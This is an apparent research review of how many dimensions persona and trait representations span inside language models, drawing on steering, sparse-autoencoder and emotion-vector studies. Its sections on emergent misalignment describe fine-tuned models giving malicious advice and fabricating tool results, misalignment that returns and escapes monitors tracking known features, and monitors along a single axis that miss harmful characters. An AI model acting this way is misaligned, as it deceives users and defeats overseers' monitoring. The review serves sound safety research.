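Iterative nullspace projection looks for more than one direction by repeatedly finding a direction, deleting it and searching what is left. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, applied it to six "personas" in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model 350 mathematics problems in two versions, one with a persona instruction such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji" and one with the plain "You are an assistant." They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, then took these steps:

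1. Fit a logistic classifier that tells the two versions apart. Its weight vector $\mathbf{w}_1$ is the first direction.
2. Delete the component along $\mathbf{w}_1$ from every activation, as in directional ablation.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains. This gives $\mathbf{w}_2$, at right angles to $\mathbf{w}_1$.
4. Continue until the classifier's accuracy falls to chance, which is 50%.

The deleted directions together span the persona's subspace, and the number of directions is the subspace's rank. The table gives the ranks at layer 20 of each model.

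| Persona | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses emoji | 22 | 27 |
| Writes in capitals | 22 | 35 |
| Indian assistant | 20 | 33 |
| Responds in Chinese | 23 | 36 |
| Refuses to answer | 22 | 26 |
| Frustrated | 18 | 28 |

Every rank is higher in Qwen2.5-7B, although its residual stream is narrower. Most of these personas are instructions about style or identity, and only frustration resembles a character trait.

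Frustration appears to use 18 directions in one model and 28 in the other, but these counts are doubtful because each persona had a single fixed instruction, whose tokens were included in the average. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the wording of that instruction. The usual method avoids this by averaging over the model's answer and using several phrasings of the instruction.

The rank also depends on the procedure. As the arithmetic above shows, deleting the difference in means would reduce a logistic classifier to chance on the same examples in one step. The iterative method instead deletes the classifier's weight vector, which may point in a different direction. With 700 prompts and about 4,000 coordinates, a classifier can separate almost any labelling of the examples, so its weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Each deletion then removes only part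 of the real difference and leaves the rest for later rounds. One of Malik and ElSherief's own checks fits this explanation. After they deleted 18 to 23 directions in Llama, 12% to 25% of the length of the difference in means remained in new examples, whereas deleting that one vector would have left none of it.

They also tested what different probes could detect after the deletions, again only in Llama. Linear probes scored between 49% and 55%, close to chance. Non-linear probes did better. One that compares each activation with known examples scored 73% to 79%, and a small neural network scored 63% to 77%. The personas therefore pass the removal test only when the probes are linear. The remaining signal might come from distinct kinds of persona behaviour, as in the sycophancy example, but it could also come from the wording of the instruction.

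### Do the extra directions do anything?

To steer with a subspace, Malik and ElSherief split each activation into the part inside it and the part outside, and multiplied the inside part by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{\text{outside}} + \beta\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{inside}}$$

A coefficient of 1 leaves the persona component unchanged, 0 deletes it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. For the emoji persona in Llama, this scaling was applied to one direction, then two, and so on up to the full set. The average number of emoji per answer rose from 9.5 with one direction to 13.5 with all of them. The answers mostly kept the emoji that earlier directions had introduced, and later directions began to remove information about the content.

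The first direction therefore produced much of the effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate what the extra directions contribute, because each one also increases the total change to the activation. Scaling up the first direction alone might have produced the same four extra emoji.

Comparisons with the ordinary single vector, the difference in means, gave mixed results. In Llama, suppression through the whole subspace lowered the frustration score by 12.3%, compared with 6.0% for the single vector. For refusal, the reductions were 4.3% with the subspace and 21.6% with the single vector. Besides using more directions, the subspace method multiplies the persona signal the prompt has already produced, while the single-vector method adds a fixed amount. Malik and ElSherief attribute the subspace's larger effects to the multiplication. A fairer comparison would multiply the component along the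 difference in means by the same $\beta$.

Some of the extra directions may also reflect the mathematics problems used to find them rather than the trait itself. When Malik and ElSherief applied the emoji subspace to general instructions, the range over which they could control emoji use shrank by 77%. With the difference in means, it grew by 38%. The order was again reversed for refusal, where the subspace transferred better, so neither method transfers better in general.

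### One direction for misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment has gone further in testing the effects of removing a direction. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. It is broader than a single trait, but it resembles a change of character.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue that one direction accounts for most of emergent misalignment. They computed the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned. Ablating it from many misaligned models made them more aligned, even though the vector came from only one of them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) summarize this work in *Persona Features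 Control Emergent Misalignment*.

This is better evidence than steering alone, because the ablation shows that the misaligned models were using the direction. It also suggests that different kinds of bad training data lead to much the same internal change. But the ablation only made the models "more aligned", so other directions may also contribute. Soligo and colleagues also used the same method to find separate vectors for specific modes of misalignment, so one general direction could coexist with several narrower ones.

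Fine-tuning with very few adjustable weights gives similar evidence that one direction can be enough to produce a trait. A rank-1 adapter is a small addition to one of a model's weight matrices, and it can only write along a single direction. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with one such adapter on one matrix. This shows that one direction is enough at the point where the adapter writes. Later layers can convert a change along one direction into changes along others, as Sinii and colleagues found with their mathematics vectors, so the misaligned behaviour need not remain one-dimensional in those layers. Cao and colleagues found that a misalignment effect in Qwen3.5-27B rose quickly up to rank 4 and levelled off at rank 10.

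### Sparse autoencoders and the toxic persona

The methods so far start from a label, such as "malicious" or "frustrated", and look for directions that match it. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Here $K$ is the size of the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the direction of entry $k$, $z_k$ is how active that entry is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the $z_k$ at zero. Researchers then infer what an entry represents from the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues call the entries latents, which is a useful distinction because an entry need not match a feature that the model uses.

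Their autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, and at most 64 could be active for any token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models were broadly misaligned. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

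To find the latents responsible for the misalignment, Wang and colleagues ran the models on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000 and steered GPT-4o with each one. For the promising latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that strongly increased misalignment in the original model. Subtracting these latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

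The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" latent, number 10 in the ranking. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. The change in this latent's activation was enough on its own to detect misalignment, separating every misaligned model from every aligned one across the advice and code datasets. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

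A single latent did not account for all the changes in behaviour. Most of the other latents concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech, sarcasm by fictional characters, and scathing reviews. The toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. The satire latent did cause factual errors, and the latent for sarcasm in fiction was the most effective at producing absurd answers. In separate tests, a latent for deception made the model more likely to claim results from tools it did not have, but the toxic persona latent did not.

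The fine-tuned models also differed in which latents they activated. Those trained on obviously wrong advice activated the latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single latent.

These results come closer to passing the added-effect test than the emoji experiment does, because the latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour as well as different amounts. But the number ten depends on where Wang and colleagues set their filters, and they steered with one latent at a time, so they did not measure whether two together do more than one. "Misalignment" is also a broad label. A sarcastic assistant and a villain can both give terrible advice, but most people would say they have different characters, so it is unsurprising that a category containing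 both has more than one direction.

### Feature splitting

The sarcasm latents are a better test case because they seem to be several versions of one trait. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of these latents were much more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not equivalent. The model could represent sarcasm along several related directions. The autoencoder could also have caused this result through feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones.

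Suppose a model has one direction for sarcasm, (1, 0, 0), one for fiction, (0, 1, 0), and one for advice, (0, 0, 1). Sarcastic fiction then has the activation (1, 1, 0), and sarcastic advice has (1, 0, 1). A dictionary with three latents can match the model's directions, but it needs two active latents for each passage. A larger dictionary can add latents along (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and then needs only one active latent per passage. Training rewards using few active latents, so it favours this second solution. The two new latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they look related but distinct, even though the model has only one direction for sarcasm.

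Steering would not expose the mistake. The sarcastic-fiction latent would make answers sarcastic and fictional, and the sarcastic-advice latent would make them sarcastic and full of advice, so they would seem to represent two kinds of sarcasm. The same may be true of GPT-4o, where the latent that best produces absurd answers is the one associated with fiction.

One way to check is to train dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer. If the number of sarcasm latents keeps growing with the dictionary, that number cannot be a count of directions in the model. Another way is to remove the direction the latents share and steer with what remains. In the example, the two latents add up to (2, 1, 1), and removing that direction from (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5), which contains fiction and advice but no sarcasm. If the remainder of a real sarcasm latent still changed how sarcastic the model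 was, sarcasm would have more than one causal direction. Wang and colleagues report results from a dictionary of only one size and do not report steering with such remainders.

Feature splitting is less likely to explain the difference between the toxic persona latent and the sarcasm latents. Wang and colleagues found the closest similarities among four of the sarcasm latents, and the toxic persona latent was not in that group.

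### Blocking the known features

Another way to test whether a few latents account for the whole effect is to prevent fine-tuning from strengthening them and see whether misalignment still appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *BLOCK-EM*. Using a method much like OpenAI's, they found a small set of latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these latents moved further in the harmful direction than it did in a frozen copy of the original.

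The penalty cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%. At one setting, penalizing latents found with bad financial advice reduced it by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The transfer between kinds of training data supports Soligo and colleagues' finding that different bad examples cause much the same internal change.

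When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, however, misalignment returned. Their evidence is consistent with the behaviour shifting to other features or layers. This does not prove that those features or layers contribute to misalignment in an ordinary misaligned model, because prolonged training under a penalty may create mechanisms that would not otherwise exist. In either case, a developer's monitor that tracks only the original latents could miss the returning misalignment.

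## How many dimensions do all characters span together?

A language model can play hundreds of characters, but the vectors for those characters overlap heavily. In the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. That number depends on the choice of characters and the counting method, and it does not tightly limit how many traits a model can express.

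### Three ways to count

Every method starts with one vector per character. Researchers usually subtract the average vector and compute the principal components, which are at right angles to one another and ranked by how much the vectors vary along them. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, its share of the total is

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Three formulas turn these shares into a number of dimensions:

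$$k_{70} = \min\Bigl\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge 0.7\Bigr\}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The 70% count, $k_{70}$, is the number of leading components that together reach 70% of the variance. The participation ratio, PR, squares each component's share of the variance, so the largest components dominate it. The effective rank, ER, is the exponential of the entropy of the shares and gives small components more weight than PR does. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in 2007 and applied the formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Applying it to the variance shares instead makes ER easier to compare with PR.

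Suppose one component has 50% of the variance, another has 20%, and thirty more have 1% each.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% of variance | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (0.25 + 0.04 + 30 × 0.0001) | 3.4 |
| Effective rank | exp(0.35 + 0.32 + 1.38) | 7.8 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 0.50 + 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.90 | 22 |

The same data therefore have 2, 3.4, 7.8 or 22 dimensions, depending on the measure. The results differ because of the long tail of small components. With ten equal components and no tail, the participation ratio and the effective rank would both be 10, and the 70% count would be 7.

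The same change can also affect the counts differently. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measured how varied models' metaphors are. Asking for a metaphor "involving time" instead of "about time" raised the effective rank of the answers by 3.4 to 4.6, but the participation ratio by only about 1.

### Role space in three models

Lu and colleagues created their list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The list mixes ordinary jobs with fantastical figures such as a leviathan and collectives such as a hive. To collect 1,200 answers per role, they chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work.

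A judge model sorted each model's answers into three groups. In "fully role-playing" answers, the model took on the character without mentioning that it was an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" answers, it still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. Lu and colleagues discarded the remaining answers. For each role, they averaged the model's middle-layer activations separately for each of the two groups that had at least ten answers. A role such as robot could therefore supply two vectors, so the analysis used 377 to 463 vectors instead of 275.

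Lu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. Each trait vector was a difference in means, as in the standard recipe.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance, roles | Components for 70% of variance, traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The dimension count for roles rises with model size, but the models come from three different families, so size may not be the reason. In Llama, the count falls from 19 to 7 when traits replace roles, so the number of dimensions is not a fixed property of the model. This drop may be because role vectors include subject matter as well as character. A mathematician and a chef will mention different things even when they answer the same question with the same temperament, whereas the two sides of a trait contrast are more likely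 to share a topic.

### What the components represent

Directions in different models have no common coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared the models indirectly. They measured each component's cosine similarity with every role vector, then checked whether the same roles scored high and low in another model.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan to characters such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Later components were less similar across models. The second components of Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, and both seemed to separate collective characters such as a swarm from individuals such as a teenager. Gemma's second component ran from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the other two was below 0.61. The third components of Qwen and Llama had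 a correlation of 0.56, and Gemma's had almost nothing in common with either.

Lu and colleagues interpret the first component as a measure of how close a character is to the model's default assistant. When they placed the default assistant on each of the top ten components, it was 3% of the way in from the most extreme role on the first component and at least 27% of the way in from either end on the other nine.

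They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully role-played characters. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. They recommend using the axis rather than the first component for work on other models, because the first component may not always separate the assistant from other characters.

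Steering away from the assistant along this axis made all three models more willing to claim another identity, so the direction has a causal effect. Lu and colleagues named the later components based on the roles that scored high and low on them, and acknowledge that steering experiments are needed to understand them properly. The counts of 4, 8 and 19 therefore include directions along which characters differ but which have not been shown to change behaviour.

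The way Lu and colleagues sorted the answers may have enlarged the first component. A "somewhat robot" vector comes from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI, and a "fully robot" vector from answers in which it does not. Including both adds variation between assistant and character that does not come from the choice of roles. But the sorting cannot fully explain the component, because the trait vectors had no such split and their first component still separated traits typical of an assistant, such as calm and conscientious, from traits such as flippant and bitter. Across models, the correlation for this trait component was above 0.81, and the correlations for the top three were all at least 0.70.

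### Before fine-tuning and in ordinary chats

Lu and colleagues fed the role-played answers of the assistant-tuned Gemma 2 27B to its base model, which was trained only to predict text, and repeated the analysis. The first three components of the two models had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, which suggests that pretraining already creates much of the structure. However, both models processed the same text, so some of the similarity may come from the answers themselves. A base model could distinguish a bard's prose from a consultant's without organising its own behaviour around that difference.

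Steering provides further evidence. When Lu and colleagues added the tuned Gemma model's Assistant Axis to the base model, the base model's descriptions of its purpose shifted towards supportive and professional roles such as therapist and consultant. The same happened in base Llama 3.1 70B. This direction therefore affects what the base models write, although Lu and colleagues tested only one of the components.

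The role components account for much less of the variation in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues analyzed activations from 18,777 assistant answers in a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance lay along these components, depending on the model. They suggest that most of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Some of the variance along the role components may also reflect vocabulary and subject matter rather than character.

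### 385 traits in a 7-billion-parameter model

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) also found a few dominant components, using a different list of traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, they extracted 385 trait directions from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The traits came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as joyful to miserable. To bring out one end of a scale, they named the trait and told the model to act as a character whom volunteers had rated near that end. The vector for each scale was the difference in means between its two ends.

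The first component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22% and the third less than 10%. Reaching 70% therefore takes at least four components, similar to the trait counts in the larger models. The participation ratio was 5.2, but reaching 90% took 21 components. As in the invented example, there are two large components and a long tail of small ones.

Geng and colleagues interpret the first component as intellectual competence, with traits such as knowledgeable and precise at one end, and the second as social warmth. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found the same two dimensions in how people judge one another. To test the resemblance, Geng and colleagues compared the model's trait vectors with 77 million human ratings of fictional characters. In the human data, two traits are similar if the same characters score high on both. Trait similarities in the model correlated with those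 in the human data at 0.77, or 0.71 without pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. The match was closest at layer 20, which Chen and colleagues had identified as relevant to other character traits in the same model.

The leading components differ in meaning from those found with Lu and colleagues' trait list. In Qwen 3 32B, the first ran from calm to mercurial traits, the second from analytical to intuitive, and the third from accessible to erudite. The models and the lists both differ, so either could explain the difference in meaning.

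### Eight reasoning personas

Smaller sets of characters span fewer dimensions. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, extracted vectors for eight styles of reasoning, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. They report an "effective rank", but their formula is the participation ratio. They measured distance between two vectors as one minus the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so vectors at right angles have a distance of 1.

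| Model | Average distance | Participation ratio | Layer selected for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 3.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.52 | 2.83 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.58 | 2.68 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.45 | 1.85 | 31 |

Eight vectors can never have more than eight dimensions, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 5.2 for 385 traits. A simple formula puts them on the same footing. If $K$ vectors have equal length and $c$ is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of them, the participation ratio measured without subtracting the average vector is

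$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,c}.$$

For Geng and colleagues' traits, $K = 385$ and a participation ratio of 5.16 imply that $c$ is about 0.19. They subtracted the average vector, but it was too short to matter much. Eight traits drawn at random from that set would have a participation ratio of roughly 3.4. The ratio for Qwen2.5-14B is slightly higher, so its reasoning personas overlap about as much as ordinary traits do in the 7B model. The personas in the other three models overlap more.

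The differences between models are hard to interpret. If the vectors come from the layers selected for steering, the comparison is between the first layer tested in one model and the last layer tested in another. Herrmann and colleagues had chosen those layers using a different set of personas. Size cannot explain the gap between the first two models, because the DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

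Herrmann and colleagues tried to predict whether an answer would be correct from how strongly each persona was active during the reasoning. They found that eight random directions predicted this about as well as the personas did. They suggest that this is because the persona vectors span only a few independent dimensions, so a similar number of random directions can capture as much.

### Does the choice of characters lower the count?

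Principal components describe the vectors being analyzed, so the result depends on which characters researchers choose. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used eight deceptive characters, seven honest ones and a default assistant in Llama 3.2 3B. The first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. When they used sycophantic and blunt characters instead, it separated those two groups. Both results largely follow from the choice of characters. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters they found reflect distinct states in the model or how they built the set.

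A short list of traits can also make a low count almost inevitable. Bhandari and colleagues found that three components explained more than 90% of the variance among their five Big Five vectors. But five vectors have at most four components once their average is subtracted, and three would explain 75% of the variance even if the vectors were equal in length and at right angles. The result shows some overlap among the vectors, but it is little evidence of how many dimensions a model has available for personality.

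Long lists have a different problem, which is redundancy. Suppose a model represents four unrelated traits with vectors of equal length. If the list has one entry for each trait, every trait has a quarter of the variance, and three components are needed to reach 70%. If the list instead has ten entries, seven of them synonyms for the first trait, the shares become 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. One component is then enough, and the participation ratio falls from 4 to 1.9, even though the model is the same. (The example leaves out the subtraction of the average.) Lists of personality words contain many near-synonyms, and Geng and colleagues removed them when testing the match with human ratings but not when counting dimensions.

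Lu and colleagues accept that their list of roles is probably incomplete and suspect that it misses some dimensions. They argue that so few components explain most of the variation that they must at least have captured important ones. This is reasonable, but a list that left out whole kinds of character would also produce a low count, so the count cannot show that the list is complete. A better test would be to compute the components from half of the roles and measure how much of the variation among the other half they explain. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because it came from one study of fairly small open models. Geng and colleagues have since added an independent list of traits, though only in one 7B model.

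### Shared prompts and averaging

The prompts could also cause a low count. Herrmann and colleagues built all eight vectors from the same template and warn that this alone could make the vectors more alike. Since they did not subtract the average vector, anything the template added to all eight would count as a large shared dimension.

Geng and colleagues checked for this kind of problem. The average of their 385 vectors was only 6.8% as long as a typical vector, and subtracting it barely changed the match with human ratings. They also repeated the extraction without naming any fictional characters. On the 220 traits for which both versions worked, the correlation with the human data fell from 0.78 to 0.64, still far above chance. When they removed the first component, the correlation across the full set was 0.61. An accident of the prompts would be unlikely to match human judgments this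 well. These checks support the arrangement of the traits more than the exact number of dimensions, which still depends on how many similar words are on the list.

Averaging can hide dimensions completely. The total variation among answers splits into two parts,

$$\Sigma_{\text{answers}} = \Sigma_{\text{between characters}} + \Sigma_{\text{within characters}},$$

and an analysis of averages includes only variation between characters. Suppose one character praises a user's poem but disputes the user's facts, while another mocks the poem and accepts the facts. If agreement is a single coordinate, their activations on the two questions are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Both average zero, so the two characters are indistinguishable in role space, even though a user would easily tell them apart.

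Averaging over too few answers would instead raise the count, because random differences between small samples spread across many dimensions and lengthen the tail. Some of Lu and colleagues' vectors may rest on as few as ten answers. If Llama produced fewer usable answers than Gemma for many roles, that could explain part of the gap between 19 and 4.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) avoids averaging over answers by recording activations before the model writes anything. It takes vectors from the last token of 1,000 persona prompts in Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, lowered the participation ratio at the final layer by 10.5% compared with the original model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Across all layers, the average difference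 between the two fine-tuned models was only half a percentage point, so the effect was mostly confined to the end of the network.

Costa and Vicente point out that the participation ratio does not change when every character moves by the same vector. Fine-tuning could therefore make all of a model's characters more malicious without changing the number of dimensions they span.

### Many traits in a few dimensions

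A space with few dimensions can still contain many distinct characters. If a model could distinguish five positions along each of four components, it could represent 5⁴ = 625 characters. With 19 components, the number would be about 19 trillion.

Traits can also outnumber dimensions, as long as they are not fully independent. A plane contains any number of directions. Two traits whose directions are 30 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so steering towards one also moves the model most of the way towards the other. They can still be different traits, because some characters will have more of one than of the other. If 240 traits lay in four dimensions, a developer could set at most four of them independently, and those settings would determine the rest.

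In practice, the traits do not lie entirely in the leading components, because counting only the components needed to explain 70% of the variance leaves out up to 30% of it. Suppose a rare trait appears in 4 of 400 role vectors and makes up half of the squared length of each of those four. It would account for only 0.5% of the total variance, so it could easily fall outside the leading components, even though it might completely determine how those four characters behave.

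Lu and colleagues report that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the default assistant along the Assistant Axis, the most important dimension. But the model complied with harmful requests more often after playing the demon than after playing the angel. A monitor that tracked only this axis would detect that the model had left its default character in both cases, but it would need at least one more direction to distinguish the angel from the demon.

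## Does dimensionality grow with hidden size?

The best evidence comes from emotion vectors in Google's Gemma 2 family, where a doubling of hidden size is associated with about a fifth more dimensions. It is unclear whether the larger hidden size causes the increase, and no published study appears to have made the same comparison for character traits.

### Why width might matter, and why it might not

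In a space with $d$ coordinates, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.021 in Gemma 2 2B (hidden size 2,304) and 0.015 in the 27B model (4,608). The number of directions that fit with little overlap grows much faster than the width does. It is always possible to find $N$ directions whose pairwise similarities all stay between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, as long as

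$$N \le e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, which keeps every pair within about nine degrees of a right angle, this guarantees room for about 425,000 directions in the 2B model. Doubling the width squares the number, so the guarantee for the 27B model, which is twice as wide, is about 180 billion.

A model has to represent grammar, facts and topics as well as personas, so a narrow model may store warmth and patience along one shared direction, while a wider one could give each its own. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that larger Qwen 2.5 models appear to support more directions that control refusal. They suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B) leaves room for more distinct directions.

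Even Gemma 2 2B has enough dimensions for all 385 of Geng and colleagues' trait vectors to be at right angles to one another, so lack of space does not force them to overlap. The overlap more likely comes from the training text. Kind characters in stories tend to be patient too, and a model predicts text better if it links the two traits. A wider model trained on similar text would learn the same link.

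The main axis of emotion recurs in unrelated models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues) reports that the first principal component of emotion vectors correlated with valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and up to 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. If training compresses character into a few such axes at any hidden size, the extra dimensions of a larger model would serve other purposes.

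A wider model might also keep the main axes and add weaker ones. Suppose a narrow model has three axes with variances of 8, 4 and 2, which gives a participation ratio of 2.3. A fourth axis with a variance of 1 raises it to 2.6, and a fifth with 0.5 raises it to 2.8. Dimensionality would then grow with width, but each new axis would add less.

### Emotion vectors in three sizes of Gemma 2

Hollowell's Gemma 2 study tests this within one family by comparing the 171 emotion vectors from all six models, taken at about two-thirds of each model's depth. Hollowell already knew the 27B base result from the earlier *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Before extracting vectors from the other five models, Hollowell registered a prediction that the first component's share of the variance would rise modestly from 2B to 27B, but it fell by almost five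 percentage points.

| Model | Hidden size | First component (%) | Second component (%) | Correlation of first component with valence | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 2,304 | 31.62 | 12.75 | 0.71 | 6.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 3,584 | 29.85 | 13.93 | 0.72 | 7.34 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 4,608 | 26.73 | 13.38 | 0.72 | 8.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 2,304 | 31.89 | 12.66 | 0.76 | 6.88 |
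| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 3,584 | 29.16 | 13.57 | 0.78 | 7.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 4,608 | 27.27 | 12.85 | 0.77 | 8.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not public | about 27 | about 14 | 0.81 | – |

(The Claude figures come from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), whose procedure Hollowell followed.)

Hollowell estimated the sampling error by recomputing everything on 1,000 resamples of the stories behind the vectors. The first component's share had a standard deviation of 0.08 or 0.09 points, so the falls of 4.88 points in the base models and 4.62 in the tuned ones are about 39 standard errors from zero. Both falls also exceed the prediction's 1-point threshold for a meaningful change. Without the correction based on neutral text, the falls were about as large, at 4.8 and 5.5 points.

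Between 2B and 27B, the second component's share of the variance rose by only 0.6 points in the base models and 0.2 in the tuned ones, so most of the variance that the first component lost went to the third and later components. The first component tracked human ratings of valence about equally well at every size.

### From variance shares to dimensions

A smaller first component does not by itself prove that the participation ratio rose. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the first two shares and $R = 1 - p_1 - p_2$ the remainder. No later component can have a larger share than the second, which limits the ratio to

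$$\frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_2 R} \;\le\; \mathrm{PR} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2}.$$

For the base models, this gives a range of 5.3 to 8.6 at 2B and 5.9 to 11.2 at 27B. These ranges overlap, so the ratio could have fallen between 2B and 27B. Hollowell then computed the ratio from all the components and found that it rose by 22% in the base models and 20% in the tuned ones.

In the base models, the number of dimensions grew far less than hidden size. Proportional growth would have taken it from 6.9 to 13.8, but the measured rise corresponds to hidden size raised to the power of about 0.28.

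The figures also suggest where the rise comes from. If the first component is left out and the other shares are rescaled to add up to 1, their participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{(1-p_1)^2}{1/\mathrm{PR} - p_1^2}.$$

Without the first component, the participation ratio is 10.4, 10.4 and 11.2 in the base models and 10.6, 10.8 and 11.4 in the tuned ones. If this ratio had stayed at its 2B value, the shrinking first component alone would still have raised the overall ratio to 8.1 in both series, which is more than four-fifths of the measured rise. Valence dominates less in the larger models, and the other components divide the remaining variance in much the same way as before. If wider models added new, weak axes, the other components should change more than this. That explanation may still be right, because the participation ratio gives small components very little weight.

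Another measure hardly moved. TwoNN estimates how many dimensions a set of points spans locally, from the distance between each point and its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second-nearest, $r_2$. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. A common form of the estimate for $K$ points is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{K}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln\bigl(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\bigr)}.$$

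The estimated local dimension was about 4.3 in all six models. Local dimension can stay constant while the participation ratio rises. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but a local dimension of 1, since one can only move along the circle. Larger models might have a similar four-dimensional arrangement of emotions that curves through more directions. Neither measure was part of the registered plan or has an error estimate, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

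### Is width the cause?

The extra room in a wider model does not by itself explain these numbers. If the 171 vectors have roughly equal lengths, a participation ratio of 6.90 implies an average squared cosine similarity of 0.140 between pairs, and 8.39 implies 0.114. Unrelated directions would average $1/d$, or 0.0004 at 2B and 0.0002 at 27B. The emotion vectors therefore overlap hundreds of times more than unrelated directions would, and the decrease of 0.026 is more than a hundred times what extra room alone would produce. Width might still matter indirectly, if narrow models learn to merge similar emotions to save space for other things.

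Training without a teacher model could also have affected how the 27B model arranges emotions. That can't explain the change from 2B to 9B, where the first component's share also fell, by 1.8 points in the base models and 2.7 in the tuned ones, while the participation ratio rose by 0.4 and 0.7. But the 9B model is 56% wider than the 2B model and has 62% more layers, so depth, as well as width, might explain the change.

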